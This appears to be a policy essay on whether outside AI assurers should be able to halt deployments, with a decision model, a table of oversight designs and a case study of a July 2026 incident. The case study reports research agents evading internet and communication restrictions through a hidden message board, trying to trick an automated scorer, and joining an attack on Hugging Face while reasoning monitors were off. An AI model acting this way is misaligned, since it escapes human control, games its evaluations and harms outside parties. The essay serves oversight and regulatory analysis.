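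ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute. OpenAI said on 9 October that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job, but that OpenAI objected to the way it was done. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor and, according to a letter from the three researchers, was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff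 from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

These accounts don't reveal what the researchers shared or exactly which rule they allegedly broke, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to talk to METR could still send it something the company has forbidden, and a company could use a vague secrecy rule to punish someone for being too candid.

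Whichever happened, OpenAI's remaining staff have a reason to say less to the next assurer. METR's August report relied on researchers willing to answer questions at short notice. If staff think the company may decide afterwards that an answer broke its rules, they will be safer referring every question to a lawyer.

The developer and the assurer could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an assessment begins, which subjects staff may discuss and which documents they may share. Staff could speak without a manager present, and somebody outside the company could decide whether a disclosure had broken the agreement. Employees can already use the EU AI Office's secure whistleblower channel, but their information then goes to a regulator and may never reach the assurer.

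## Should assurers be able to stop a deployment?

An assurer with expert staff, enough money and full access may still reach a conclusion that the developer rejects. People who agree on what expertise and access assurers need still disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop the system, because the power to stop it makes an assurer's mistakes much more harmful.

### Arguments for a power to stop

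Developers may ignore a warning when acting on it would be expensive or delay their work. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as saying that "even staff at AI labs feel powerless to control the pace of change". Competition makes this worse because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Executives who would like to slow down together might welcome an outside body with the power to stop deployments if it applied the same test to every company.

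But someone who can stop a system won't necessarily do so. American regulators had that power at Davis-Besse and over the 737 MAX, and hesitated to use it. A private assurer that depends on the developer for its fee would probably hesitate longer.

Supporters also argue that a delayed model can still be released later, while some harms, such as the theft of a model, can't be undone. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outsiders who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If so, clearer evidence of danger could come only from a disaster.

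Delay can do irreversible harm too, for example to patients who would have benefited from a better diagnostic tool. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench policies that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they act too late. California's SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies are supposed to check what the companies say.

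A power to stop a deployment would also help assurers get information, because they could withhold consent until they had seen the records. When METR investigated the break-in, the agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could hardly have excluded the fixes if it had needed METR's consent to restart the work. However, a legal right of access backed by fines, like the one in the EU's AI Act, could achieve much of this without a veto.

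### Arguments against it

One objection is that assurers aren't accurate enough to have a veto, since every false alarm would delay a safe product. Supporters reply that assurers can become more accurate, and that the law can limit vetoes to a few serious dangers.

Another objection is that a veto blurs responsibility. The law can prevent much of this by keeping the developer liable whatever the assurer decides, as EU product law does. But developers already have other ways to contest liability. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that under EU product liability law a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether courts should accept this argument from an AI company without examining what it did to prevent the escape.

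An assurer with a veto might also become too cautious. Victims may sue if it approves a model that later causes a catastrophe, but if it blocks a safe model, the people who would have benefited will probably never know. The assurer therefore has a reason to refuse whenever it is in doubt. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, designed so that victims can still hold somebody liable. The protection has to be conditional, because an assurer that could never be liable would have less reason to be careful.

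The more power an assurer has, the more a developer gains by influencing it. A company might offer a well-paid job to the person who decides its launch date, even if it wouldn't do so for someone who only writes a report. Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before people move between the industry and auditing, in either direction, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop around for a lenient auditor. These rules would help, but assurers can feel pressure even without a veto. METR couldn't stop anything at OpenAI, but it still worried that outsiders would lose their access if its report was harsh.

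Finally, assurers are unelected, and a testing firm has no special authority to decide whether a powerful model is worth its risks. That decision involves weighing one group's safety against another's benefits. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubt that even American states have the political legitimacy to decide questions of national security. The obvious answer, which the FRONTIER Act adopts, is to have the assurer report and let a public authority decide whether to order a stop. That authority still needs enough expertise to judge whether the assurer is right.

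### When does stopping on a warning pay?

A simple model shows how much depends on the assurer's accuracy. The numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured them for real assurers of AI. Let

- *p* be the chance that a system is seriously unsafe;
- *s* be the share of unsafe systems that the assurer catches;
- *f* be the share of safe systems on which it raises a false alarm;
- *L* be the loss averted by stopping an unsafe system;
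- *D* be the cost of stopping a system, whether or not it is safe.

The assurer correctly warns about a share *ps* of all systems and wrongly warns about a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Stopping every system it warns about therefore averts an average loss of *psL* per system assessed and costs *D*[*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]. It pays when

*L*/*D* > 1 + (1 − *p*)*f* / (*ps*).

Suppose 2% of systems are seriously unsafe, and the assurer catches 60% of those but raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems, it correctly stops 12 and wrongly stops 98. These stops do more good than harm only if the loss averted by each correct stop is more than about 9.2 times the loss caused by each stop, correct or not. A better assurer, which catches 90% of unsafe systems and raises false alarms on only 2% of safe ones, correctly stops 18 and wrongly stops about 20, which lowers the required ratio to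 about 2.1.

Most of this improvement comes from raising fewer false alarms. If the first assurer caught 90% of unsafe systems but kept its old false-alarm rate, the bar would fall only to 6.4. If it kept its old catch rate and cut false alarms to 2%, the bar would fall to 2.6. Small changes in how the assurer treats safe systems have a large effect because safe systems greatly outnumber unsafe ones in this example.

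Whether a veto is worth having therefore depends on the assurer's competence. If *L* is very large, even a poor assurer's veto can be worthwhile, which is why people who fear catastrophes are often willing to accept many false alarms. But catastrophic faults may also be rare. If only one system in 1,000 is seriously unsafe, *L* has to exceed about 168 before the first assurer's veto is worth having.

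The model also shows why a developer might ignore a warning that everyone else wants it to heed. Suppose the loss averted is 20 times the cost of stopping, but the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss and the whole cost. The ratio of loss to cost is then 20 for society, which is above the bar for both assurers, but only 2 for the developer, which is below both bars. A selfish developer would therefore go ahead even after a warning from the better assurer.

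A veto adds nothing when the developer would act on the warning anyway. It could do harm if the developer is good at telling correct warnings from false ones. Suppose the developer acts on nine out of ten of the first assurer's correct warnings and half of its false ones. Out of 1,000 systems, a veto would then stop about one more unsafe system and 49 more safe ones, and the bar would rise to about 42. Anyone who proposes a veto should therefore look for evidence that developers override correct warnings, not just that they override warnings.

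The harm done by stopping a deployment also depends on how long the stop lasts. A two-week delay does much less harm than a ban, and gives a second team time to check the system. If that team also caught 90% of unsafe systems and raised false alarms on 10% of safe ones, it would confirm about 11 of the first assurer's 12 correct warnings but only about 10 of its 98 false ones. The bar for continuing the stop would fall to about 1.9. The gain would be smaller if both teams often made the same mistakes.

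### Between advice and a veto

Several designs give an assurer's warning more force than a report without giving the assurer the last word.

| Design | Who decides | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The developer | The system goes ahead |
| Duty to notify | The developer, but a regulator knows of the danger | The system goes ahead |
| Default delay | A named executive, who can overrule the delay in writing | The system waits until the delay ends |
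| Hold point | A regulator or other named body | The system waits |
| Emergency order | A public authority, subject to appeal | The system goes ahead; an existing order expires |
| Assurer's veto | The assurer | The system waits |

A duty to notify requires the assurer or the developer to tell a regulator about a serious danger or incident. The AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could send a brief notice while still dealing with an incident and a full report afterwards. They also warn that if a company must report whatever its risk assessments find, it has a reason to assess less. A duty to notify therefore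 needs a minimum standard for the assessments. A false warning does little harm, but notification achieves nothing unless the regulator can act.

With a default delay, an assurer's serious warning would pause the work for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks. A named executive could end the pause early, but only by giving written reasons to the assurer and the regulator. The developer would keep the final decision and the responsibility, but the burden of making the case, which today usually falls on the people who want to wait, would shift to those who want to go ahead. An executive might start overriding warnings out of habit, so somebody would have to review the overrides later and ask what happened.

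A hold point demands more of the developer, and a slow regulator can delay a project without finding any danger. American drug regulation limits this problem with a deadline. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files its plan and can normally begin after 30 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. A similar deadline for AI would protect developers from delays by an overworked regulator, but it would let dangerous work begin if the regulator hadn't had time to read the plan.

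An emergency order, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, lets a public authority stop work that has already begun. A time limit and an appeal reduce the harm from a mistaken order. But the authority must first learn of the danger, so this design depends on someone else having a duty to notify it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is a test of these designs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June OpenAI began training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It meant to prevent many of the AI agents running on these models from going online or communicating with one another. The agents got round both restrictions through a shared internal software service, which they used as a message board.

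In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with the problem in July didn't know about the message board or understand how significant it was. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed a known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

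About 1,200 agents used the board over the next five days, according to METR, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the 1,200 had been working on tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. OpenAI found that a few others refused.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack. It told the public the next day. Hugging Face had therefore announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

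OpenAI already had a system that monitored its models' written reasoning. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. METR didn't check the claim because OpenAI's fixes were outside its scope. The Decoder reports that METR has called for deeper investigations, in which independent researchers would examine whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the causes.

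After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models. In late August its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and the company reported "significant cost and delays" to its research. It also wrote clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default delay inside the company takes effect much faster than a regulator could act, but OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it.

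### Who could have stopped it?

There were three points at which someone might have prevented the attack or cut it short.

The earliest was in late May, when a duty to notify could have given a regulator about six weeks' warning. But that would have happened only if the staff who saw the agents' behaviour recognised that it was serious, and if the rule covered an escape that had not yet hurt anyone. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that misbehaviour by a model without a concrete consequence has no obvious deadline. Even a clear duty might not have worked. Soares reports that the Commission admitted OpenAI had failed to file a required report on another incident in May, when its models escaped a test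 and interacted with RubyGems, an outside software service.

A better opportunity came in early July, when OpenAI decided to resume the evaluations. If the outage had triggered a default delay, an executive would have had to explain in writing how the agents had reached the internet and why they couldn't do so again. A reviewer at a hold point could have asked the same questions. The reviewer probably wouldn't have found the unknown software flaws that the agents later exploited, but could have asked, without much technical skill, whether the company's existing system for monitoring the agents' reasoning was switched on.

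The last opportunity was during the attack, when only OpenAI's staff or an automatic shutdown could have acted quickly enough, and both depended on monitoring that wasn't running. An emergency order could not have helped, because no authority knew what was happening. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also have required an imminent risk of catastrophe, and the break-in, though serious, fell far short of that. By the time the public learned who was responsible, OpenAI had already begun to stop the evaluations, so an order to do so would have added little.

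The power best suited to this incident is therefore a hold point during development, before a company evaluates a highly capable model with reduced safeguards and again before it restarts after an escape. Developers run these evaluations to find out how dangerous a model is, so a long wait would delay that knowledge. A short deadline and a brief list of required precautions would limit the delay and keep most of the benefit.

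It also matters who holds the power to stop a deployment. An internal safety team can act within minutes, but its members work for the executives who want the results. A private assurer stationed at the company, as California's proposed Assure Act would require, might have noticed the warning signs in May, but would have needed a way to make the company act on its objection. A public regulator would have the authority to delay a restart but would be too slow to interrupt an attack. The most promising division is probably to let an internal team stop work immediately and to require a regulator's consent before the company restarts after a serious escape. In July 2026 no outside body had a clear legal power to block a restart, and the Commission couldn't enforce the AI Act's rules for these models until 2 August.

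### Why rules about products missed it

A hold point before release would have made no difference, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. An assessor who examined only the company's products might also have found them much safer. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions instead of the evaluation's set-up, which customers never saw.

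Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to assumptions taken from product law: that development ends before use begins, and that the risk comes from customers' use. A frontier developer may use an internal model for months while continuing to change it. An internal model also produces no customer complaints or press reviews, so a regulator may not know it exists.

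Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. But it defines "putting into service" to include a company's own use, so a model that does real work for its developer might be covered. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls the matter "an open question". One argument for covering such models is that the Act can apply when people in the EU use a system's output. But a separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer could argue that its internal models qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

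The July evaluation is harder to classify than ordinary internal use, because it began as a test but the model reached another company's computers. The testing exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office.

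The Commission takes a broad view of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and told Soares that it applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It may soon have to defend this position. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. However, the lawyers quoted in October by Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, thought that the research exemption covered testing.

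Even if the Commission wins that argument, its power to order a model off the market will be of little use if the model was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. Pandit suggests that regulators spell out the precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. Such an order would have been useful in early July, but no one was able to give it.

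State laws in California, New York and Illinois mention internal use but might not have required a report of the break-in. According to Arnold and Llerena, all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the break-in arguably does not meet all these conditions. A regulator would often need the report to find out whether the conditions had been met.

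Legislators could close much of the gap by tying duties to events inside the company instead of to a sale. The trigger might be the first internal use of a model above a certain capability, a decision to run it without its usual safeguards, or an escape from a test. Arnold and Llerena also favour regular reports on unreleased models, which would avoid a rush of assessments just before launch. But the developer would usually be the first to know of such an event, and might have to judge whether it was serious enough to count. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site. An AI regulator that relied only on developers' reports would probably miss cases that the developer itself hadn't understood, as happened at OpenAI in May.
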